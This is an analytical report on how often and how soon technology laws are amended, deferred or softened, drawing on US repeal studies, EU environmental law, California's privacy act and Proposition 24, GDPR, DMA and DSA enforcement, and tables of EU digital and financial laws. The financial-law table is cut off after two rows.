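American studies usually follow only important laws and count only large changes. In one, summarised by the political science site Good Authority, Jordan Ragusa estimated how likely each landmark US law from 1951 to 2006 was to lose at least one major provision in each two-year Congress. The chance rose over the first ten years to a peak of about 13%, then fell to perhaps 3% after 40 years.

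Ragusa used the model in 2010 to estimate the chance that Congress would repeal at least one major provision of that year's health care reform, the Affordable Care Act. The estimate ranged from 52% to 69%, depending on who controlled Congress and the presidency, and was high largely because the law was so big. In January 2013 Congress repealed the Act's long-term care insurance scheme, which the government had already abandoned as unworkable, and in 2019 it repealed three of the Act's taxes. The rest of the law largely survived more than fifty votes to repeal it.

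Outright repeals of major laws are rare. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) found 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per Congress. The main causes were partisan. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. Tax laws and wartime laws were repealed more often than others.

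Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* gives several reasons why repealing a law is harder than passing one. Legislators drafting a new law can include something for everyone whose vote they need, but a repeal only restores the old position. By the time a repeal is attempted, companies and voters who benefit from the law will fight to keep it, and the party that passed it will defend it as part of its record. Ragusa therefore thought two recent laws, one subsidising clean energy and one subsidising chip factories, had a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024, although almost every Republican had voted against them.

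That forecast was half right. In July 2025 Congress passed a law that ended or shortened many of the clean energy tax credits, less than three years after creating them. The same law raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. A study that counted amendments without separating cuts from expansions would record one change to each law.

Who controls the government when a law passes also seems to affect how long the law stays unchanged, though the evidence is mixed. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that major US laws were less durable when different parties had controlled Congress and the presidency at enactment. In the four European countries, laws passed under larger majorities were less durable, mainly in Italy and Britain. This may be because an American party usually needs to control the House, the Senate and the presidency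 to undo its rivals' laws, whereas a European government with a large majority can easily revise its own.

*EU law revisions and legislative drift* (Borghetto and Mäder, 2014) followed 158 major EU acts between 1958 and 2003. It found that major revisions were more likely when decision-makers' preferences had shifted since the act was passed. This suggests that technology laws may be more open to major revision when they pass under one Commission and Parliament and take effect under the next.

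### Why the peaks differ

Brenner and Fazekas suggest that European laws stabilize sooner than American ones, after about 30 months rather than ten years. But their study followed no law for more than seven years, which weakens the comparison because it could not have detected a peak in changes at ten years.

The studies also count different events. The European figures cover any amendment, including early corrections of mistakes that officials noticed as soon as they began to apply the law. The American figures cover the loss of a major provision, which usually happens only after opponents of the law win power. The EU study of major acts matches the American ones on timing, since Brenner and Fazekas list it among those that found the highest risk in the first ten years. The difference in timing therefore probably depends more on the size of the change than on the continent.

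Both patterns may apply to the same law. A firm could reasonably expect small repairs in the first two or three years, and the greatest risk of a major cut later, after one or more elections. The Commission first proposed major amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, more than nine years after the law was adopted.

Amendments can also leave the basic policy in place for a long time. Close referendums in US states can show how long policies last, because those that barely passed should be similar to those that barely failed. Among more than 800 state policies put to close votes since 1900, just under 80% of those that narrowly passed were in place in some version a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Policies that affected more people directly or drew more press coverage before the vote were less likely to last, which suggests that prominent technology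 laws may be less durable.

### Which way the changes go

Two studies of EU environmental law recorded the direction of change. In *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, Gravey and Jordan (2016) chose 19 laws that the Commission or national governments had openly targeted for cuts between 1992 and 2014. They compared successive versions of each law across 47 reforms and recorded whether each requirement had expanded, shrunk or stayed the same.

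Sixteen of the 19 laws (84%) had something cut, but cuts were less common than expansion or no change. The share of cuts was highest, at 12%, when measured by whether individual instruments in each law, such as a pollution limit or a duty to report, had disappeared. That share was 6% in the 18 reforms that did not follow an open call for cuts.

Individual laws varied widely around these averages. A 2006 reform of the rules on bathing water removed 26 instruments and added 10, while successive reforms of the rules on shipping waste removed 4 and added 30. These counts give every instrument equal weight, so a law that gained ten minor reporting duties but lost its only important limit would appear to have grown.

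The 84% isn't a base rate for how often laws are softened, because Gravey and Jordan included only laws that somebody wanted to cut and that legislators later reformed. The low share of cuts is more informative, because a sample chosen this way should contain more cuts than an ordinary one.

In *EU environmental policy in times of crisis*, Burns, Eckersley and Tobin (2019) scored a wider sample of 68 environmental proposals against the existing rules. The Commission made these proposals and legislators adopted them between 2004 and 2014. Only 2 of the 36 proposals from the first five years weakened the existing rules, compared with 6 of the 32 from the next five, after the financial crisis. With numbers this small, the rise could easily be due to chance. Over the whole decade, 8 of the 68 proposals (12%) weakened the rules, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 22%.

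This sample includes completely new laws, which have fewer existing protections to weaken, so the rate for amendments alone might be higher. The scoring also required judging whether gains in one part of a proposal outweighed losses in another. Parliament and the Council slightly raised the average score between proposal and adoption in both periods, so the final laws were no weaker on average than the Commission's drafts.

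*Policy dismantling at EU level*, a later study covering 1992 to 2016, still found few cuts to EU environmental law and attributes this partly to early attempts being symbolic. But all three studies end before the EU's recent efforts to simplify its laws, including the large cuts to the sustainability directives in 2026. The studies show that legislators can amend a law many times without removing most of its substance, but the rates they report may be lower than current ones.

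### California's privacy law before it took effect

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the first broad consumer privacy law in any US state, has been weakened and strengthened several times. It began as a proposed ballot measure for November 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for the campaign, which collected more than 600,000 signatures.

Technology companies opposed the measure, but they had a reason to prefer a law from the legislature. California's legislators can amend their own laws by an ordinary majority, but they can amend a law passed by voters only as far as that law allows. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a similar act in time. Legislators passed one without a vote against it, and the governor signed it on 28 June 2018, the last day to take a measure off the ballot. The sponsors withdrew the measure the same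 day (Entrikin, 2019).

The act let Californians find out what personal data larger companies held about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. It was weaker than the ballot measure in one important way, because it let people sue companies only over certain data breaches. That concession came before enactment, so it doesn't count as softening.

In September 2018, within three months of enactment, legislators gave the state's attorney general six more months, until July 2020, to write the detailed rules. They also barred the attorney general from enforcing the act until 1 July 2020 or six months after the final rules were issued, whichever came first. Companies still had to comply from 1 January 2020, but for up to six months nobody could punish most violations.

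Business groups backed many more amendments in 2019, and most of the far-reaching ones failed. A Senate committee rejected a bill that would have narrowed the definition of personal information. A bill to strengthen the law by letting people sue over any violation also failed. The amendments the governor signed in October made some permanent cuts, such as an exemption for data that car dealers and manufacturers share for repairs and recalls. The largest cuts lasted one year and exempted companies from most duties concerning data about their own staff and job applicants, and about people who dealt with them on behalf of another business.

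The act took effect on 1 January 2020, as planned. In March, at the start of the pandemic, more than 60 companies and trade groups asked the attorney general, Xavier Becerra, to postpone enforcement until January 2021. Becerra refused, and his office began sending warning letters on 1 July. The detailed rules were not ready until 14 August, six weeks after enforcement began. The first public penalty came in August 2022, almost 32 months after the act took effect, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million.

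### A second ballot measure

The 2019 bills convinced Mactaggart that the legislature would eventually weaken the act. In September 2019 he announced a second ballot measure, which became Proposition 24, and 56% of voters approved it in November 2020. Most of its amendments to the act took effect in January 2023.

Proposition 24 gave people the right to correct their data and to limit the use of sensitive information, such as their health or precise location. People could already refuse the sale of their data, and the measure also let them refuse its sharing for targeted advertising. Companies no longer automatically got 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. The measure also created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce rules, with at least $10 million a year in funding.

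Parts of Proposition 24 softened the law. The original act applied to companies that handled the data of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, even if their revenue was low. The measure raised that threshold to 100,000 consumers or households. It also extended the temporary exemptions for staff and business contacts until January 2023.

Employers then sought another extension, but the legislature ended its 2022 session without passing one. Employees therefore gained rights such as access and deletion on 1 January 2023, three years later than the original act had said. Repeated postponements of the Sarbanes-Oxley audit, by contrast, ended in a permanent exemption for small American companies.

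The new agency was supposed to finish its rules by July 2022, a year before enforcement could begin. It completed the first set on 29 March 2023, nine months late. The California Chamber of Commerce sued the next day, arguing that voters had intended to give companies a full year to prepare. On 30 June 2023, a day before enforcement was due to start, a trial judge agreed and blocked enforcement of the new rules until 29 March 2024. An appeals court reversed that decision on 9 February 2024, seven weeks before the block was due to end.

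The dispute was narrower than many headlines suggested, because the agency could still enforce the duties written into the act and the older rules from 2020. The judge's order also guaranteed an extra year before enforcement of each later set of rules, and the appeal removed that guarantee.

### The rules on automated decisions

One of those later sets of rules dealt with automated decisions, such as a computer system's rejection of a job applicant. Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules letting people find out how companies use such systems and opt out of them. It left most of the details to the agency, including which systems to cover.

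The agency began with a broad draft. In November 2024 its board voted 4 to 1 to start the formal process for adopting it. Mactaggart, by then a board member, voted no because he thought the draft went too far. The agency estimated that the full package, which also included rules on risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year. Business groups, some legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom also pressed the agency to narrow it.

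| | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | Makes a decision or plays a key part in a human's decision | Replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making |
| Decisions covered | Lending, housing, education, jobs, health care, insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Lending, housing, education, jobs and health care |
| Targeted advertising | Covered | Not covered |
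| Extensive profiling of workers, students and people in public places | Covered | Not covered by the rules on automated decisions |
| Training of automated systems | Covered | Only a risk assessment, in some cases |

Under the final rules, a company that uses a covered system must tell people beforehand, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and in many cases let them opt out. It can often offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out. But these duties don't apply if a person who understands the system's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Privacy groups objected that companies could easily avoid the duties by adding a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the system. Whether companies can do this depends on how strictly the agency checks that the review is real.

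The state's rule-review office approved the package in September 2025, more than three years after the deadline in Proposition 24. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies that already use automated systems for covered decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They have until the end of 2027 to assess the risks of existing activities. The first reports on cybersecurity audits are due between April 2028 and April 2030, with the largest companies reporting first.

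Whether the narrowing counts as weakening is debatable. No company had duties under the 2024 draft, so a count of changes to binding law should exclude the narrowing, as it would a failed bill. Privacy advocates can reply that voters ordered an opt-out from automated decisions and the agency applied it to fewer systems than the text allowed. Proposition 24 was worded broadly enough to permit either version. The delay is easier to classify because the act set a deadline and the agency missed it.

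### What protected the core of the act

The rights to see, delete and stop the sale of personal data took effect on the original date and remain in the act. The threat of a ballot measure clearly helped to create them, since the legislature passed the act on the last possible day. It is less clear how much the threat protected them in 2019, because legislators rejected the most damaging bills before Mactaggart announced the second measure. They did know, however, that a wealthy campaigner could propose another measure.

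Proposition 24 made the act harder to weaken. Legislators can still amend it by a simple majority, but only if the change is consistent with, and furthers, the act's purpose of protecting privacy. A broad exemption could therefore be challenged in court, which may help explain why some of the best-known amendments since 2020 have added protections. In 2024, for example, legislators classed brain-activity data collected by devices as sensitive. In 2025 they required web browsers, starting in January 2027, to offer a setting that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. Colorado's legislature faced no such restriction when it replaced the state's AI law.

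The restriction applies to legislators, so the agency can still choose narrow rules where the act leaves it a choice. A dedicated agency with guaranteed funding can keep enforcing a law after public interest fades, but it also gives companies a single place to apply pressure. In California, the duties most exposed to this pressure were the ones voters had left for the agency to define.

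## From start date to fines: enforcement of the GDPR and later EU digital laws

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018, the date set in its text. Ireland, where Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok have their European headquarters, took more than three years to impose its first large fine, a delay that a count of start dates would miss.

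The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. Organisations need a legal ground, such as consent, to use this data. They must also tell people what they do with it, keep it secure and report leaks. Each country has a data protection authority that enforces these duties and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

### Where cross-border cases waited

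A social network with users in every member state could face 27 investigations into the same practice. To avoid this, the GDPR puts one authority in charge of a cross-border case, normally the one in the country where the company has its main EU office. A disputed case goes through seven steps:

1. Somebody complains, usually to the authority in their own country, or an authority opens an inquiry on its own initiative.
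2. The authorities work out which of them leads, and the others hand over their complaints.
3. The lead authority investigates and hears the company's side.
4. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
5. If the authorities can't settle an objection, they vote on it in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where every national authority has a seat. This should take one or two months.
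6. The lead authority issues the final decision within a month.
7. The company can appeal to the courts of the lead authority's country.

The GDPR sets no deadline for the investigation or the draft decision, and the biggest cases were held up at these stages. On the day the law began to apply, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against Google and Facebook, arguing that the companies forced people to accept the use of their data. Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, so Google had no lead authority and the French regulator could act alone. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the complaint. The Facebook complaint went to the Irish regulator, which took more than 40 months to send out a draft decision and announced the final one in January 2023, 55 months after the complaint. The two cases raised different legal questions, so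 the procedure may not explain the whole difference in time.

Resolving disagreements between authorities took less time than the Irish investigation and led to much larger fines. In its draft decision, Ireland proposed fining Facebook between €28 million and €36 million. The fine rose to €210 million after the other authorities outvoted Ireland on the main legal question. In an earlier case against WhatsApp, the fine rose from a proposed maximum of €50 million to €225 million. Ireland's draft decision on Meta's transfers of data to the United States included no fine, but the final fine was €1.2 billion, the largest so far.

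Eight of the ten largest GDPR fines came from Ireland, and they show roughly how long a big case takes.

| Company and subject | Inquiry opened | Fine | Months | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, leaked contact details | April 2021 | November 2022 | 19 | €265m |
| Instagram, children's data | September 2020 | September 2022 | 24 | €405m |
| TikTok, children's data | September 2021 | September 2023 | 24 | €345m |
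| WhatsApp, information for users | December 2018 | September 2021 | 33 | €225m |
| Meta, transfers to the US | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 | €1.2bn |
| TikTok, transfers to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | 43 | €530m |
| LinkedIn, targeted advertising | August 2018 | October 2024 | 74 | €310m |
| Meta, security breach | October 2018 | December 2024 | 74 | €251m |

The median of 33 months excludes appeals and any time between a complaint and the opening of an inquiry. It also excludes cases that are still open, so the true figure for large cases is probably higher. Most cross-border cases are much smaller. According to the EDPB, the authorities opened 414 cross-border cases in 2025 and began 1,299 procedures under the lead-authority system, of which 572 led to final decisions.

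Staff shortages explain some of the waiting. The Irish regulator had about 110 staff and a budget of about €12 million in 2018, when it became responsible for most of the world's largest internet companies. By 2024 it had about 250 staff and €28 million. The EDPB's secretariat was also small, with 47 staff in 2025. Its head, Isabelle Vereecken, said in the EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026) that she should have asked for more people at the start.

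In *Data Protection Day* (2025), noyb argues that the real problem is a lack of political will. It cites the Dutch data protection authority, whose budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. In 2023 the authority had a budget of almost €37 million and imposed just under €2 million in fines. But noyb's figures on fines stop in 2023, and in 2024 the authority fined Uber €290 million. When a big case takes years, the effect of extra funding on fines will also take years to appear.

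Legislators have since set the missing deadlines in a regulation adopted in November 2025. The lead authority will have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complicated cases. The regulation strengthens the GDPR's enforcement without changing companies' duties, but it applies only from 2 April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

### How many fines, and how large

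The law firm DLA Piper adds up the fines that authorities in the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein make public. Its annual totals run from late January to late January.

| Period | Fines |
|---|---|
| May 2018 to January 2020 | €0.11bn |
| 2020 | €0.16bn |
| 2021 | €1.1bn |
| 2022 | €1.56bn |
| 2023 | €1.78bn |
| 2024 | €1.2bn |
| 2025 | €1.2bn |

The first 32 months produced less than 4% of the total. Large GDPR fines seemed very rare in early 2021, but that conclusion was out of date a year later. Two fines, Luxembourg's against Amazon and Ireland's against WhatsApp, account for most of the increase in 2021.

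Total GDPR fines had reached €7.1 billion by January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Ireland imposed 57% of this. The ten largest fines add up to €4.57 billion, or 64% of the total. The true concentration may be slightly higher, because the French figures include some fines under the separate cookie rules. Yearly totals therefore depend heavily on when a few Irish cases finish, and a fall from one year to the next is weak evidence of how strict regulators have become.

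Most GDPR cases end without a fine. Using the EDPB's statistics for 2018 to 2023, noyb calculated that data protection authorities imposed a fine in 1.3% of cases, counting both complaints and inquiries the authorities opened themselves. The share ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia.

The share of cases that end in a fine is a poor guide to how much companies pay. Slovakia had the highest share, but its fines since 2018 total only about €0.7 million. France fined in 0.10% of cases, one of the lowest shares, but has the second-highest total. A regulator with limited staff can pursue many small violations or a few large ones, and the Slovak and French regulators seem to have chosen differently.

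The 1.3% figure also makes authorities seem to ignore violations more often than they do. Some complaints are unfounded, several people may complain about the same practice, and an authority can order a company to change without fining it. To show how unusual the figure is, noyb noted that Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022 but only 378 data protection fines, from 15,128 complaints. The comparison is flawed because a complaint only alleges a violation, whereas a speed camera records one. The more serious criticism is that even obvious violations, such as failing to answer a person's request for a copy of their data, often go unpunished.

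Even a large fine may be annulled years later. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 over targeted advertising, then the largest GDPR fine. Amazon appealed that October, and a court heard the case in January 2024 and upheld the fine in March 2025, according to CNPD (2025). In March 2026, nearly five years after the regulator's decision, a higher court annulled the fine. The judges largely confirmed the violations but sent the case back to the regulator for a new analysis, Paperjam reported. The regulator had not carried out its first analysis properly, according to Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026).

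No overall figure seems to exist for the share of fines that courts reduce or annul. The Amazon ruling alone removed about 10% of the value in DLA Piper's January 2026 total. DLA Piper (2024) mentions successful appeals in several countries. In 2020 a German court cut a €9.6 million fine against the telecoms company 1&1 to €900,000. Britain's regulator cut one proposed fine by 80% and another by 90% before imposing them, and DLA Piper concluded that appealing is often worthwhile. At least one of the ten largest fines, TikTok's €530 million, was still under appeal in early 2026, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*.

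Companies and regulators also challenge the EDPB's decisions in court. The EDPB was a party to 15 cases in the EU courts in 2025. Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp had brought nine of them, and the Irish regulator had brought three.

### The Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act

For its next two big digital laws, the EU put the Commission in charge of supervising the largest companies, partly to avoid another backlog of cases in one country. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers "gatekeepers", companies whose app stores, search engines or similar services other businesses depend on. Among other things, it bars them from favouring their own products. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other harms online. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that at least about 10% of the EU's population use every month.

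| Law and first fine | Duties applied from | Date of fine | Months | Amount | Maximum, as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, first large fine (Google, France) | 25 May 2018 | 21 January 2019 | 8 | €50m | 4% |
| GDPR, first large Irish fine (WhatsApp) | 25 May 2018 | 2 September 2021 | 39 | €225m | 4% |
| DMA (Apple and Meta) | 7 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 | €500m and €200m | 10% |
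| DSA (X) | 25 August 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 27 | €120m | 6% |

The figures depend on which start dates and fines are counted. Small GDPR fines came sooner. In September 2018, for example, Austria's regulator fined a betting shop €4,800 for a security camera that filmed the pavement. The DMA formally applied from May 2023, but the Commission first had to name the gatekeepers and then give them six months to comply. Counting from May 2023 gives almost 24 months instead of 13. The DSA's general rules for smaller platforms started in February 2024, under national regulators.

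The Commission opened its first DMA investigations less than three weeks after the gatekeepers' duties began, and its first formal DSA case, against X, in December 2023. The DMA cases against Apple and Meta took 13 months from formal opening to fine, close to the DMA's 12-month target. The X case took 24 months. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google under the DMA and the shopping site AliExpress under the DSA, each after 28 months. A single central enforcer seems faster than the Irish regulator, whose largest cases took a median of 33 months, but there are only five Commission cases to compare. The comparison matters for AI because the Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models.

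Fines under the DMA have been a tiny fraction of the legal maximum, which is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Apple's €500 million fine was about 0.14% of its turnover, and Meta's €200 million fine was about 0.13%. Google was fined €890 million, of which €460 million concerned its search engine. The search fine was for a violation that had lasted 28 months, and it equalled 0.13% of the parent company's turnover (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

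Meta's €1.2 billion fine under the GDPR was about 1.1% of its turnover, more than a quarter of the maximum. According to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026), the €550 million fine against AliExpress was the largest under the DSA at the time. That fine was roughly 0.4% of the turnover of AliExpress's parent company, Alibaba, also far below the maximum.

A low percentage doesn't prove that enforcement is weak, because legal maximums exist for the worst cases and the Commission can impose further penalties for each day a company fails to comply. The Commission also ordered Google to change how it treats competing services, which may cost Google more than the fine. But a company deciding whether to comply would be wrong to treat the maximum as the likely penalty.

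Enforcement against American companies also carries political risk. The Commission announced the Google fines while new US tariffs were looming (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). This suggests that the pressure hasn't stopped enforcement, though it may have affected the timing or size of the fines.

The group of companies under supervision can also grow after a law starts. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, and Roblox and Reddit to its list of very large platforms, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The special duties for listed companies begin four months after the Commission notifies them. The strictest part of the DSA therefore starts more than three years later for ChatGPT than for the first platforms on the list. This would not be counted as a delay in a comparison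 of start dates, since the law worked as written.

### Do companies change before anyone fines them?

Critics of GDPR enforcement argue that companies can safely ignore a duty if 98.7% of cases end without a fine. Defenders can reply that a law is meant to change conduct, and that the number of fines is a poor measure of this. If everyone obeyed a law, regulators would never fine anyone. Few fines are consistent with both views, so choosing between them requires evidence of what companies did.

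The strongest evidence of early change comes from before the first large fine in January 2019. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2019) followed more than 6,000 popular websites across the EU. The share with a cookie notice rose from 46% in January 2018 to 62% by the end of May, and more sites had a privacy policy. But the amount of tracking stayed about the same, which suggests that many sites changed what they told visitors more than how they handled their data.

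*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology companies to collect or handle EU visitors' data. By the end of 2018, the number had returned to its earlier level. Websites may have been cautious at first and relaxed when no penalties followed, or they may have needed time to set up consent notices before lawfully bringing back the same companies.

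Some changes lasted longer. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer and colleagues used records from a cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR started, the European firms stored 26% less data than they otherwise would have. They made this expensive change before Ireland had imposed any large fines. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store. Leaving the market is one way to avoid breaking the law, but legislators don't usually want firms to do that.

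*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) also supports the critics. It checked 680 British websites that used one of the five most common consent tools and found that only 11.8% met a minimal reading of the legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. Anyone with a browser can see a consent notice, so widespread violations there make it hard to assume good compliance in less visible areas.

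In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. These are opinions rather than measures of conduct, and they were collected by a group that campaigns for more fines. Still, the second figure gives some support to both views, because if one company's fine influences many others, regulators need to fine some violators but not all of them.

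Under the newer laws, some companies have changed their products before being fined. In April 2024 the Commission opened a DSA case over TikTok Lite, an app that paid users in points for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The case ended after 105 days without a fine. Apple began allowing rival app stores on iPhones in the EU in March 2024, when its DMA duties started. The Commission later fined it for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

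Companies probably make visible changes around the start date even without fines, and some make costly ones. Changes that threaten a company's main source of income seem to need enforcement. Meta, for example, kept citing its contracts with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising until the Irish decision of January 2023, then switched to a different basis within months. Time to first fine is therefore useful for judging how a regulator performs, but it doesn't reliably show when a law starts to have any effect.

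Slow enforcement is also hard to classify as forbearance. Britain announced a grace period for its cookie rule, but Ireland never announced one for the GDPR, and its regulator was investigating large companies from 2018. But a company under investigation for six years may benefit as much as it would from an official grace period, and no list of deferrals would include that delay.

### Proposals to soften the GDPR

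Proposals to cut the GDPR's duties came seven years after the law began to apply. In May 2025 the Commission proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of how they use personal data, unless the use was likely to put people at high risk. The existing exemption covers organisations with fewer than 250 employees but has more exceptions. The European Data Protection Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported the general aim, because the change was limited and did not affect the law's main principles.

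The larger proposal came on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission presented it as a way to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data, which could put some data outside the GDPR. It would also let companies use personal data more easily to develop and run AI systems, including some sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident.

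Other parts would require companies to tell regulators only about data breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report them. This would soften the law, but it might also help enforcement. Regulators received an average of 443 breach reports a day in the year to January 2026, up from 363 a year earlier, and DLA Piper suggested that regulators wanted more time for serious breaches.

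The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported the changes to breach reporting but strongly opposed the new definition of personal data, arguing that it went far beyond a technical amendment. The member states seem to have agreed about the definition. They announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymised data, meaning data with names or other direct identifiers replaced, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) explained.

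Both sides still criticised the member states. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, objected that they were opening personal data to AI training and weakening privacy. The Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that they were retreating from simplification. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments of their own, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a campaign site that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy.

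In early December 2026 the Digital Omnibus changes to the GDPR were still proposals, so they don't yet count as softening. Parliament and the member states had yet to agree on a common text. Enforcement of the GDPR started slowly, but this didn't lead to quick cuts. If legislators adopt the package, the GDPR's first major cuts will come more than eight years after companies first had to comply.

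## Estimating the rates from a fixed list of laws

The GDPR and most of the EU's other big digital laws started to apply on the dates set in their texts, but laws that start on time rarely come up in discussions of regulatory delay. Suppose 20 of 100 laws start late, and an observer remembers half of the late ones but only a tenth of the others. The observer will remember 10 late laws and 8 on-time ones, and will conclude that 56% of laws start late when the true rate is 20%.

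Statisticians call this selection bias. Collecting more cases doesn't reduce it if they come to mind in the same way. The remedy is to choose the laws by a rule unrelated to delay and keep every law on the list, whatever happened to it.

### Choosing the laws first

*The Top 20 EU Digital Laws* (Zenner and Marcus, 2025) lists the laws that Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, and Marcus, an economist at the think tank CEPS, considered essential for anyone working on digital policy. They chose the laws based on their own work and conversations with other experts. Removing the AI Act and a health data law adopted in 2025 leaves 18 laws, all adopted between 2014 and 2024. The estimates exclude AI laws so that their record can later be used to test the rates.

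The list dates from August 2025, when most of the start dates had passed, and public fights over those dates may have made some laws seem more important. An earlier list, from June 2024, avoids part of this problem because it predates the EU's move to amend many laws at once. Bruegel's *A dataset on EU legislation for the digital world* (2024) named the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the Data Act and the AI Act as the most important digital laws of the previous five years. Apart from the AI Act, only the Data Act had yet to start. It started on time, but one law is very little evidence.

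The 18 laws are also a small part of the total. The *EU Digital Laws Report* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a count of 101 EU digital laws adopted by the end of the 2019 to 2024 term. Prominent laws probably attract more lobbying, so the 18 may be more likely to be delayed than the rest.

There seems to be no ready-made list of financial laws that required new technical systems, so the second list follows a rule. It contains new EU laws from 2014 to 2024 that made firms build systems for trading, settling, paying for or reporting transactions, or for calculating the figures that retail investors see. It leaves out laws already on the digital list and amendments to older laws. Someone else might read the rule differently, so this list is less reliable than the first.

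A law counts as deferred if legislators or the Commission postponed its main duties for most of the firms or products it covers. For the financial laws, the main duties are the ones that needed the new systems. A law counts as softened only if legislators amended the law itself between its enactment and five years after its start.

A law is included in the count of deferrals only once its original start date has passed. Otherwise the rate would be too high, because a law due in 2027 would count if legislators had already postponed it but not if they hadn't. Two of the 18 digital laws are not yet counted. The Product Liability Directive starts on 9 December 2026, four days too late to be included. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products, had reporting duties due on 11 September 2026, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *European Digital Regulation*,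 but its main duties start in December 2027.

### The two lists

| Digital law | Enacted | Planned start | Actual start | Softened within five years of start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eIDAS (electronic identity) | July 2014 | July 2016 | On time | No |
| GDPR | April 2016 | May 2018 | On time | No |
| Electronic Communications Code | December 2018 | December 2020 | On time in EU law, late in most countries | No |
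| Cybersecurity Act | April 2019 | June 2019 | On time | No |
| Copyright Directive | April 2019 | June 2021 | On time in EU law, late in most countries | No |
| Data Governance Act | May 2022 | September 2023 | On time | Not so far |
| Digital Markets Act | September 2022 | May 2023 | On time | Not so far |
| Digital Services Act | October 2022 | February 2024 | On time | Not so far |
| NIS2 (cybersecurity) | December 2022 | October 2024 | On time in EU law, late in most countries | Not so far |
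| DORA (computer risks in finance) | December 2022 | January 2025 | On time | Not so far |
| General Product Safety Regulation | May 2023 | December 2024 | On time | Not so far |
| MiCA (crypto-assets) | May 2023 | June and December 2024 | On time | Not so far |
| Chips Act | September 2023 | September 2023 | On time | Not so far |
| Data Act | December 2023 | September 2025 | On time | Not so far |
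| Political Advertising Regulation | March 2024 | October 2025 | On time | Not so far |
| European Media Freedom Act | April 2024 | August 2025 | On time | Not so far |
| Cyber Resilience Act | October 2024 | December 2027 | Pending | Not so far |
| Product Liability Directive | October 2024 | December 2026 | Pending | Not so far |

Legislators did not defer the main duties of any of the 16 digital laws that have reached their start date. The table excludes small technical amendments, and a close reading of every amended text might find minor cuts. The GDPR's record-keeping duty will probably cover fewer organizations soon. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reported that Parliament voted in late November 2026 to raise the size limit for the exemption to 1,000 employees, with exceptions. But that vote came more than eight years after the law's start date, outside the five-year window.

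| Financial law | Enacted | Planned start | Actual start | Delay | Softened within five years of start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Abuse Regulation | April 2014 | July 2016 | July 2016 | None | Yes, for companies on markets for small firms |
| MiFID II | May 2014 | January 2017 | January 2018 | 12 months | Yes |
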